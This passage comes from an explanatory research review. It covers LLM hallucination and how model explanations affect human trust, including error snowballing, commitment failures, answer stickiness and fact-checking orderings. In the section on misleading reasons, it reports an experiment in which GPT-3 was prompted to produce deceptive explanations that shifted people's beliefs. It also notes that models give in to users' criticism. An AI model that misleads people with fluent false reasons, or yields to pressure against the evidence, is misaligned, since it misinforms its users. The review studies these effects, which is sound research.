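| 1.7 billion | 90.1% | 95.3% | 5.8% | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 66.5% | 92.2% | 38.7% | 25.7 | 5.9 |
| 8 billion | 42.4% | 69.2% | 63.2% | 26.8 | 3.1 |
| 14 billion | 15.8% | 35.9% | 127.2% | 20.1 | 3.0 |
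| 32 billion | 13.8% | 45.5% | 229.6% | 31.7 | 5.2 |

The largest model's biographies were still far more accurate at the end than the smallest model's were at the start. The odds grew faster in the 4-billion-parameter model than in the two smallest, but the growth rate did not increase steadily in larger models. The biographies covered only 64 people, so the figures for individual models are uncertain. On a larger test with 401 topics, the 4-billion model had the greatest rise, at 22.9 percentage points, compared with 17.0 points for the 32-billion model.

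The same problem affects Chakrabarti's more direct measure of snowballing, which compares how often a claim is unsupported after an unsupported claim and after a supported one. To reduce the effect of differences in topic difficulty, he used only responses with both kinds of claim. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 80% of claims were unsupported after an unsupported claim and 74% after a supported one. In the 8-billion model, the figures were 50% and 29%. The ratio between the two rates rose from 1.08 to 1.71, but the difference was already 20 percentage points in the 1.7-billion model and stayed at about 21 in the 4- and 8-billion models.

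So an unsupported claim predicts another one, and the strength of this link changed little across most of these sizes. It is less clear whether the first causes the second. A biography usually starts with what made a person famous and moves on to lesser-known details, so later claims may be harder to get right. Two neighbouring claims may also both be wrong because they concern the same obscure part of someone's life.

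To test causation, Chakrabarti used a larger model to adjust a smaller model's choice of tokens. When the two models' predictions diverged past a threshold, his program made the smaller model less likely to choose tokens on which their disagreement was unusual, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This removed between 35% and 74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the response. He concludes that errors come from how a model selects tokens as well as from missing knowledge. But the larger model contains more knowledge, and its predictions influenced which tokens were chosen, so some of the improvement may have come from that knowledge.

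### Wrong answers with the right one available

Larger models may also give more wrong answers in cases where they assign substantial probability to the right one. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured the probability a model gave to the right answer as it began to reply, by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin an accepted version of the answer. For Saint Basil's Cathedral, one model gave a total of about 50% to "Saint", "St" and another opening, but it started with "Mos" because that was the single most likely token, at 31%.

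The researchers call a wrong answer a commitment failure if the right answer's opening tokens had a total probability of at least 0.2. The table shows their results for Llama models on 3,000 short questions. The last column is an estimate that assumes nearly every correct answer also reached 0.2, as the researchers report 95% did in a Qwen model.

| Llama parameters | Wrong answers | Commitment failures | Share of wrong answers | Failures when the right answer had at least 0.2 |
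|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2,559 | 401 | 16% | About 48% |
| 3 billion | 2,054 | 577 | 28% | About 38% |
| 8 billion | 2,018 | 657 | 33% | About 40% |
| 70 billion | 1,659 | 780 | 47% | About 37% |

The count of commitment failures nearly doubled while the total number of wrong answers fell, so this increase, unlike Chakrabarti's relative rises, doesn't come only from dividing by a smaller number. But larger models had the right answer available far more often, and when they did, they were no more likely to miss it. The estimate for Qwen models also falls, from about 65% for the smallest to 42% for the largest.

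It is also doubtful how many of these models had the right answer to begin with. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the first token was right and the error came later. For example, a model might write "Adam Levine" when the answer is Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is poor evidence that the model had the economist as its answer, because the probability would be just as high if its answer had been the singer all along.

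Some of the answers counted as wrong may have been right, because Yeom and colleagues marked an answer wrong if it did not contain one of the accepted wordings. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.7% on a mixture of two question sets, one of them TriviaQA, whereas a Llama model of that size scored 90.9% on TriviaQA in the first-token experiment described earlier. The other question set and differences in prompting could account for much of this gap. But a correct answer in an unexpected wording would look like a commitment failure, and larger models would produce more such answers.

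The cases in which the first token itself was wrong are better evidence. There were 84 in the smallest Llama model, 178 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 170 in the largest. They show that a model can start on a wrong answer while giving substantial probability to the right one. Because the models were asked only for short replies, it remains unknown what happens if a model then explains the wrong answer.

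### Does written reasoning make a model more confident?

A model's confidence can appear in its wording, such as "I am fairly sure", or in the probabilities it assigns to tokens. The two can differ, so evidence that reasoning raises one may not apply to the other.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example of a model expressing more confidence as it reasons. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was answering a question about when a scientist had received recognition from AAAI, an association of AI researchers. It first suggested "maybe in 2005". With more reasoning, it wrote that it could check the man's CV and that it knew of the list of fellows on AAAI's website. It ended with "fairly sure it's 2005", which was wrong.

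The model had not consulted a CV or a website, so its reasoning added statements that sounded like evidence but no actual evidence about the date. The paper reports that longer reasoning led models to attempt more questions that they could not answer correctly, and that wrong final answers also appeared earlier and more often in the reasoning. This resembles the explanation effect in people, but the change from "maybe" to "fairly sure" is a single example. A proper test would measure how much the supporting statements change the probability the model assigns to 2005, and compare that with the change after the same amount of text on another subject.

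Chakrabarti's measurements come closer to showing how a model's probabilities change after a false claim, though his models were writing long answers without a chain of thought. Their uncertainty about the next token rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then halved in less than one token. He also calculated semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' measure of how much several sampled answers vary in meaning. It was 28–34% lower for unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first unsupported claim in a response.

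Detectors that look for uncertainty would therefore be more likely to miss the follow-up errors than the original one. The model has not necessarily become more convinced of the original claim. If a biography names the wrong university, for example, the model can be certain which city that university is in while remaining uncertain whether the person studied there.

Instruction training may also make models more decisive. When Yeom and colleagues' models started with a wrong token, the average probability of that token rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-trained Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In versions without instruction training, it stayed at around 0.30 at every size. The models assigned these probabilities before writing anything, so explaining the answer can't have caused the higher confidence.

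*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review of reasoning models, points out that a longer chain of thought offers more opportunities both to make mistakes and to correct them. It argues that experiments should count corrections as well as new false claims. On Zhang and colleagues' questions about primes, reasoning before answering prevented most errors, probably because the model could check each step by calculation. A model has no similar way to check a date it never learned.

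A model can also reason from someone else's mistake. *PVFH-Bench* (2026) asks models about objects that are not in a picture. Average accuracy across five models fell from 60.93% to 40.16% when they used reasoning.

### Attachment to its own answer

A model is less likely to change its earlier answer when it can see that answer, even if it has never explained it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Google's Gemma 3 12B answered questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers then gave it advice that supposedly came from another model and asked for a final answer. Gemma could see its first answer in only half of the trials, because the researchers replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

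Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Showing the first answer also raised the probability that Gemma gave it by 0.21 on average. The researchers had recorded the original probability but left it out of the conversation.

When the researchers replaced Gemma's answer with a wrong one in an easier task, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible. This suggests that Gemma was not simply copying the answer it saw. The effect was about as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so Gemma was also not just preferring information in the prompt to information learned in training.

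Most surprisingly, the effect disappeared when Gemma was told that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. Gemma then changed its own answer 33.2% of the time when it could see that answer and 31.3% when it could not. An ideal reasoner would instead give more weight to another model's answer, which is new evidence, than to its own, which only repeats a judgment it has already made.

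The visible answer also made Gemma harder to correct. When the advice contradicted its first answer, Gemma switched in 85.0% of trials with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Yet Gemma still gave contrary advice too much weight. If *p* is the model's confidence in its answer and *a* is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, its new confidence in a two-option question should be

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

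If a model has a confidence of 0.8 in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, its confidence should fall to about 0.63, so it should keep its answer. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as much as it should have. In this example, a fall that large would leave its confidence at about 0.37, and it would switch answers. Supporting advice had almost exactly the effect it should.

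This helps explain how a model can both cling to an answer and give it up too easily. It favours its own answer when that answer is visible, but it overreacts to disagreement, which fits Wu's finding that most models gave in to a user's criticism. Which tendency prevails will depend on how strongly the other party objects.

Gemma's first answers were single letters, so the experiment tests commitment without explanation and can't show whether writing a justification would have made Gemma less likely to change its answer. To test this, researchers could have a model give the same answer with and without reasons, then offer the same contrary advice in both cases. The version without reasons should include unrelated text of the same length, so that the answer is equally far back in the conversation.

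False claims can also persist because a model fails to use new evidence. *MedBench v5* (2026) tested three medical models on cases in which information was missing, contradictory or late. These problems had an inconsistent effect on how many unsupported claims the models made at first, but more often made the models keep such claims through later turns and use them in the diagnosis. The worst combination was incomplete and delayed evidence.

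A model can keep a false claim and still reach the right answer, for example when the answer doesn't depend on the claim. *PHRBench* (2026), which studies reasoning after a hallucination, therefore assesses how a response handles the false claim separately from whether the final answer is correct. Checking only final answers would miss some of the false claims that a reader would see.

### Writing an essay for one side

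An experiment with GPT-4o raises the possibility that producing arguments changes a model's later judgments in a way that resembles cognitive dissonance. The experiment copied a classic method for testing Festinger's theory of dissonance, in which psychologists gently push people into taking a position they don't hold to see whether their attitudes shift towards it (Harvard Gazette, *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so*, 2025).

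Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then asked it to evaluate him. Its evaluations were more positive after a favourable essay and more negative after a critical one. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments study finds*, this happened even though the researchers had told it not to base its answers on the essay. In a second study, the shifts were larger when the prompt made it seem that GPT-4o had chosen which essay to write. Dissonance theory predicts this effect of choice in people, because someone ordered to write an essay doesn't need to justify having written it.

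Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, objected that any slanted text in the conversation might have the same effect. They repeated the first study three times. In some trials GPT-4o wrote the essay, and in others the user's message contained it. The evaluations shifted toward the essay's position in both cases, whether the researchers used the ordinary chat interface, sent the messages through a program, or put everything into a single block of text.

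This shows that GPT-4o didn't have to write the essay for it to have an effect. It does not explain why the impression of choice mattered, because Cummins and colleagues repeated only the first study. They suggest that the choice effect could be one of the many cases in which a small change in wording greatly changes a model's output. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence. They also say they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient. The cleanest test of the choice effect would place the same essay after each version of the prompt, so that only the wording about choice differed.

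Cummins and colleagues write that a model does not meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's, but in the latitude experiment Gemma favoured a visible answer only when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own. The kind of text may explain the difference. An answer of "b" contains no argument, so it can influence the model only through who gave it, whereas an essay criticising Putin gives the model material to draw on regardless of who wrote it.

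The essay study, like the Swedish study of political opinions, measured an attitude rather than a belief about a fact. Researchers could extend it to facts by having a model write a case for a false claim it normally rejects, then asking it whether the claim is true. They could also show the text to another copy of the model and attribute it to a stranger, which would separate the effect of writing the case from the effect of reading it.

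## Do explanations make readers accept a model's false claims?

People who explain a claim themselves tend to believe it more, but chatbot users only read explanations, so the effect of reading needs separate experiments. In most of these, people see a model's answer with or without reasons and decide whether to accept it. They usually accept more answers, both right and wrong, when they see reasons.

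### When an explanation is evidence

A reader who takes a good explanation as a sign that a claim is true isn't necessarily making a mistake. It depends on whether false claims are harder to explain well. By Bayes' rule,

odds after reading = odds before × P(good explanation | true) / P(good explanation | false).

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the speaker can give a convincing explanation for 80% of true claims but only 20% of false ones. A convincing explanation then raises the odds that the claim is true from 1:1 to 4:1, so the reader should be 80% sure of it. If the speaker can explain false claims as convincingly as true ones, the explanation should leave the reader at 50%.

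People often get stuck when they try to explain something they don't understand, which can show a listener that they don't understand it, but language models rarely do. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT justify both the right and the wrong answer to 12 hard questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They asked 308 American adults to rate from 1 to 7 how well each response justified its answer. Explanations of right answers scored 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51, so the apparent quality of an explanation gave these readers no evidence of whether the answer was right. An expert might have seen a difference, since the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer.

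Readers can also mistake a model's explanation of a fact for an explanation of how the model reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them interpreted its explanations at least partly in this way.

### Misleading reasons for headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of a reason from the effect of hearing that a claim is true. Their 589 American participants each rated 20 true and false news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. Some participants, chosen at random, saw only a label ("This is true" or "This is false"), while the others also saw a reason. Everyone received both honest feedback and deceptive feedback,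 which called a false headline true or a true one false.

GPT-3 wrote the explanations by completing sentences such as "This is TRUE because…". The researchers kept those closest in meaning to the headline and checked their accuracy and logic, which left one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The table shows average belief after the feedback, calculated from the paper's regression.

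| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Honest label with a reason | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Deceptive label | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Deceptive label with a reason | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Most of the effect came from the labels. Belief in false headlines was 0.71 points higher after a deceptive label than after an honest one, and adding reasons widened this gap by 0.32. Belief in true headlines was 1.01 points lower after a deceptive label than after an honest one, and 1.41 points lower when reasons were added. (The paper's text gives 1.72 and 0.72 for true headlines, but these coefficients measure how much the effect on true headlines differed from the effect on false ones.) After deceptive reasons, people believed the false headlines slightly more than the true ones, though on average they still leaned towards thinking both false.

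Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Honest feedback probably agreed more often with what people already thought, leaving them less to revise, so the deceptive explanations may not have been better arguments.

The researchers classed a reason as logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the label was right. "Animals with small brains forget everything in three seconds, and goldfish have small brains" would be a valid argument for the goldfish myth, although its first half is false. "Goldfish have small brains" alone would not be. On false headlines, invalid logic reduced the effect of a deceptive explanation by 0.35 points, about as much as giving reasons had increased it. On true headlines, invalid logic made no significant difference. But the difference between its effects on false and true headlines was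 not significant either, so this is weak evidence that logic matters only for false ones.

Danry and colleagues suggest teaching people to spot invalid arguments, but this would not protect them against valid arguments from false premises, which were more persuasive. A habit of careful thinking did not clearly help either, since scores on a test of reflective reasoning made no significant difference. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more easily misled by a deceptive explanation.

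Reasons also added almost nothing to the label's effect when another 610 people judged trivia instead of headlines. Belief in false trivia was 1.19 points higher after a deceptive label than after an honest one, and reasons increased that gap by only 0.01. Perhaps people had so little prior opinion about the trivia that the label alone was enough to persuade them.

The researchers asked GPT-3 for misleading reasons and kept the most relevant ones, so their results show how fluent reasons can affect people's beliefs, but not how often a model misleads people by accident.

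### More agreement without better judgment

Kim and colleagues measured how often readers gave the same answer as the model after seeing its response. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. Agreement with wrong answers started higher because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. When the answer was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of readers who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 28%, so fewer sought information that might have corrected them.

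Longer explanations can make readers more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), participants saw answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right, and they gave higher estimates when the explanation was longer.

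The researchers then calculated how often a reader would give a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Readers scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the explanations did not convey information the models had about which answers were doubtful.

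Longer explanations don't always increase agreement much more than brief ones. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), people agreed with an AI system 77.3% of the time without its reasoning, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Agreement rose even though the researchers had told participants that the system lacked a crucial piece of information, which the participants had.

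Two experiments also found that how advice is presented affects how often people follow it more than how well they judge it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often with neutral or mildly persuasive explanations than with none, but they were no more accurate. Extremely persuasive explanations seemed to have less of this effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four increasingly rich forms of advice. The results differed almost exactly as they would have if people had simply agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

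### Chains of thought and explanations written afterwards

Chatbots now often show a chain of thought or a summary of one. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared these with explanations written after the answer. The problems came from a difficult engineering entrance exam, and the 125 participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but probably not enough to solve them. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

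The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five formats. They defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that were actually wrong.

| What readers saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
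| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade readers without informing them, and that only the two-sided format helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest with no explanation. The full chain of thought led readers to accept many more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they judged answers correctly as often as readers who saw the two-sided format. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of these by about four judgments, and the two-sided format's advantage on them was about seven. Both differences could be due to chance.

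The explanations differed much more in how helpful readers found them. Readers said that 83.0% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the chains of thought. Yet a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the one-sided arguments, so readers found another model's text more helpful for understanding R1's reasoning than the chains of thought.

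These ratings also help to test when an explanation is evidence that an answer is right. The published percentages imply that answers were right about 55% of the time when readers found the chain of thought helpful and 44% when they did not. For one-sided arguments, the figures were about 51% and 47%. The gap may be larger for chains of thought because they can show that a model had trouble reaching its answer, while a text written to defend the answer hides this. The samples are too small to be sure. Readers greatly overestimated the value of a chain of thought they found helpful, accepting 87% of the answers that came with one.

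### Showing both sides

Readers who see the case for and against a claim can compare them, but they judge less accurately when the model is right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people, in five groups of only 16, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. The explanations came from the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and the wrong ones were ordinary mistakes, unlike GPT-3's deceptive reasons.

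| What readers saw with the claim | Readers correct when ChatGPT was right | Readers correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Whether the two-sided format is better overall depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *a*, readers will do equally well with either format when

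0.87*a* + 0.35(1 − *a*) = 0.73*a* + 0.56(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.6. By these figures, two-sided arguments help only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims, so its ordinary explanations gave better results on average. Palod and colleagues set their model's accuracy at 50%, which favoured the two-sided format. Someone who cares much more about avoiding false claims than about missing true ones might still prefer it.

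Two-sided arguments can also give readers only competing assertions. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that ranking, and its argument against the claim put him fifth. Without a source, a reader could not tell which ranking was correct.

### Links, documents and contradictions

Links to sources can make readers less likely to accept a model's wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, links without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2%. With both links and an explanation, agreement was 76.9%. Participants clicked a link only about a quarter of the time when links were available. When the model was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though people who click may also be more careful in other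 ways. The links in the experiment were real and relevant, which a model's citations often are not.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a more detailed display that links each claim in an answer to its evidence. The 26 participants said they trusted the model less with this display, but they did not rely on the model significantly less.

Readers used evidence far more when they could open it beside the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on claims, with two documents for each claim in the same window. Almost two-thirds opened both documents every time. Participants accepted 35.5% of wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict, and 32.1% with an explanation of why the system was uncertain.

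These differences were not statistically significant, and Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when evidence is available. But the four-point increase for ordinary explanations is close to the 4.6 points that Kim and colleagues found, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of that size. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of contradicting the system, which made it easier to avoid accepting its verdict.

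Explanations had mixed effects on checking. Some participants said they used them to find errors in the system's logic. Yet 83% of participants without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Sun (2026), whose thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes this experiment, argues that researchers should measure separately whether people find an explanation understandable, whether it helps them, and whether it reflects the model's computation.

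An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting the answer. One wrong explanation in the experiment by Kim and colleagues included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Readers accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves, so differences between the questions may account for some of this gap.

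Si and colleagues found that contradictions were also the most common reason readers gave for correctly rejecting ChatGPT's explanations. But readers have to notice the contradictions, and about seven in ten still accepted the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that those who agreed with the model and trusted it more tended to detect fewer errors.

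Steyvers and colleagues tried a remedy that does not require readers to find the error themselves. They selected the trials in which the model's wording matched its confidence, as when it said "I am not sure" about an answer to which it gave a low probability. On those trials, readers were better at judging which answers were right, although their own answers to the questions did not improve. This approach works only to the extent that the model is more confident when it is right. If a model is confident in a common misconception, matching its wording to its confidence would make readers more certain of the mistake.

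## Does checking a claim before explaining it reduce errors?

Checking claims first can remove many errors, but most of the evidence comes from lists, biographies, exam answers and financial figures rather than explanations. The benefit depends on what the checker can consult and whether it has access to the text it is checking. Checkers also reject some true claims.

A check tests a particular claim. Omar's team gave models reading patient cases a one-line reminder that made them more careful but didn't require them to test any claim.

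### Four orders of work

Suppose a user asks whether goldfish forget everything after three seconds, and why. A model, or a program that runs one, could order the verdict, the reasons and any check in four ways.

| Order | What happens with the goldfish claim |
|---|---|
| Verdict, then reasons | The model writes "true" or "false", then gives reasons. |
| Reasons, then verdict | The model discusses goldfish memory, then writes "true" or "false". |
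| Check and explanation in one text | The model tests the claim, for instance by recalling experiments on goldfish, then goes on to an explanation. |
| Separate check, then explanation | A fresh run of the model, another model or a database tests the claim. The model explains the claim only if it passes. |

Writing a verdict before explaining it doesn't test whether the verdict is right, and commitment to the verdict may then shape the reasons given for it.

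Writing reasons before a verdict doesn't necessarily test the claim either, because the model may only produce reasons that support it. A check needs a question whose answer could count against the claim. For a claim about goldfish memory, the question could be how long goldfish have remembered things in experiments.

Only the order in the last row, verify-then-explain, has a rule for stopping. If the claim fails the check, the model doesn't explain it.

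A reasoning model can also examine a claim at length in a private chain of thought and then begin its answer with the verdict, so the order the user sees may differ from the order in which the model worked.

### Verdict first or reasons first?

In 2023, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues found that models were better at fact-checking when they wrote their reasons before the verdict, according to *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026). Devasier gave three models 500 real-world claims, each with evidence, and asked for a verdict and a short justification. His results show a smaller and less consistent difference than Pelrine's.

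| Model | Correct with verdict first | Correct with reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.5% | 88.0% |

The largest difference is 2.8 percentage points, or 14 claims, and Devasier ran each test only once. Two of the models also did not strictly follow the order he asked for. Qwen3-8B ran with thinking mode on, so it could reason before writing either part. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which starts with a masked answer and can fill in its tokens in any order. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, whichever part came first. Only the Llama results test the order in an ordinary language model without separate reasoning.

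Because LLaDA can write around words that are already in place, Devasier inserted wrong verdicts to see how the model would justify them. In 44% of cases, the justification supported the right verdict instead. In the other 56%, it supported the wrong one, usually through bad logic but sometimes with invented facts. For example, one claim correctly stated that Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court after her confirmation on October 26, 2020. With the verdict set to "false", LLaDA wrote that her confirmation was on September 26, although the evidence contained no dates.

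Devasier then gave LLaDA these justifications, with words such as "true" and "false" masked, and asked for a new verdict. It recognised only 17.2% of the true claims as true. With justifications written by people, it judged 97.1% of all claims correctly. So when reasons come first, the verdict's accuracy depends on how good the reasons are. When Devasier stopped LLaDA from giving a verdict until it had written 90% of its justification, its accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. But LLaDA doesn't normally work this way, so the result may not apply to models that write from left to right.

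Larger models' scores also changed little in a test by Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, where eleven models judged whether documents supported claims. Asking the models to write an explanation for the reader before the verdict changed GPT-4o's average score from 76.1 to 75.7 and GPT-5.2's from 86.1 to 86.0. The largest change was a fall of 2.2 points, for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode. However, both versions of the prompt already told the models to think step by step before answering, so the test shows that an additional explanation made little difference but doesn't show whether the order of reasoning and verdict matters.

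The same paper reports that *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found no difference in a small checking model's results whether it answered directly or reasoned first. The written reasoning was still useful because people could check it for mistakes.

The kind of text a model writes before its verdict may matter more than whether it writes any. *FaithLens* trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to write only an explanation for the reader before its verdict, and the model scored 75.8. The score rose to 81.2 when the model was trained to write step-by-step reasoning instead, and to 82.6 when it was trained to write both. Step-by-step reasoning may help more because the model has to work out a conclusion rather than just present one.

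In *VeriSpoof* (2026), a paper on fake speech recordings, reasoning before giving a verdict helped on one task and hurt on another. When one model judged immediately whether a recording contained a fake passage, its accuracy was 48.4%, near chance. Accuracy rose to 97.6% when the model first wrote down where the fake passage was, which made it inspect the recording piece by piece. The model also had to decide whether two recordings came from the same speech generator. Some pairs came from different generators that shared every attribute on the model's list. When the model compared those attributes first, it tended to call these pairs the same, and its accuracy was only 31%, compared with 67% when it gave its verdict first. A different language model reached 76% even when it compared the attributes first, so the harm depends on the model.

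### Checking a guess before solving

A model can also check a proposed answer before working out its own. In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) gave models a guess with each problem and told them to verify the guess, then find the answer step by step. The guess could be arbitrary. For mathematics problems it was always "1", and for multiple-choice questions it was a random option.

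They illustrate the method with a familiar puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. People and models tend to answer that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first checks a guess of $1 for the ball, it has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. The model's text then includes both conditions, which can guide it to the right answer of 5 cents.

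Wu and Yao argue that checking a guess rules out some wrong answers. Suppose a model would give the right answer 50% of the time, an answer that breaks an overlooked condition 30% of the time, and some other wrong answer 20% of the time. Checking raises the probability of the right answer to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 71%, but only if the model notices the condition and rejects the answers that break it.

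They compared the method with ordinary step-by-step prompting on models with between one billion and 72 billion parameters.

| Test | Gain in accuracy, by model | Extra tokens on average |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 4.5 to 12.8 points | 46% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 3.2 to 8.8 points | 37% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 1.0 to 4.6 points | 22% |

The smallest models gained a lot in mathematics but were not included in the GPQA comparison. Even so, each of the four models tested on all three benchmarks gained less on GPQA than on either mathematics test. This fits the explanation, because if a model lacks a fact, the question may contain nothing that rules out a wrong guess. GPQA-Diamond also has only 198 questions, so a gain of one percentage point is about two questions. Wu and Yao report that the method cut the errors of Gemini 3 Pro, a much stronger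 model, by about 30% on this test, from roughly 14 wrong answers to 10.

Verifying first also turned some right answers wrong, especially in smaller models. In a problem about omelets, one model correctly rejected the guess but then counted the three eggs per omelet twice and answered 21 dozen instead of 7. For cases where reliability is critical, Wu and Yao suggest accepting an answer only if the model reaches it both with and without the check.

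In these tests, the models checked a guess that was usually wrong and then solved a problem. They did not have to explain a fact or decide whether a claim deserved an explanation. The method might help with a question like "Why do goldfish forget everything after three seconds?" if the model knows of evidence against the myth, but the gains in mathematics don't show that it would.

### Chain-of-Verification

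A check in the same text as a claim has a weakness, which is that the model reads the claim while checking it. Zhang and colleagues' models, for example, rejected most of their own false supporting claims when asked about them in a new conversation. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned such separate questioning into a method with four steps:

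1. The model drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York City, it might list Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. Here it says Chicago.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and writes a new version, without Clinton.

The researchers varied how the model carried out the third step. In the joint version, it wrote the questions and answers in one text that also contained the draft. In the two-step version, it answered all the questions together in a new prompt without the draft. In the factored version, it answered each question in a separate prompt.

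The factored version hides the draft because a language model's answer depends on the text before it. If *d* is the draft and *v* is a checking question, the joint version draws its answer from P(answer | *d*, *v*), while the factored version uses P(answer | *v*). If the draft gives New York as Clinton's birthplace, "New York" can become a more probable answer to the checking question. The model would then repeat the claim instead of testing it. Hiding the draft removes that influence but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

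The table shows results for 56 questions, each asking for people of a certain profession born in a certain city. The model was Llama 65B, which is now very old.

| Method | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step version removed about three-quarters of the wrong names, but also about a third of the right ones. Hiding the draft helped, but giving each question its own prompt did not improve the results further on this test.

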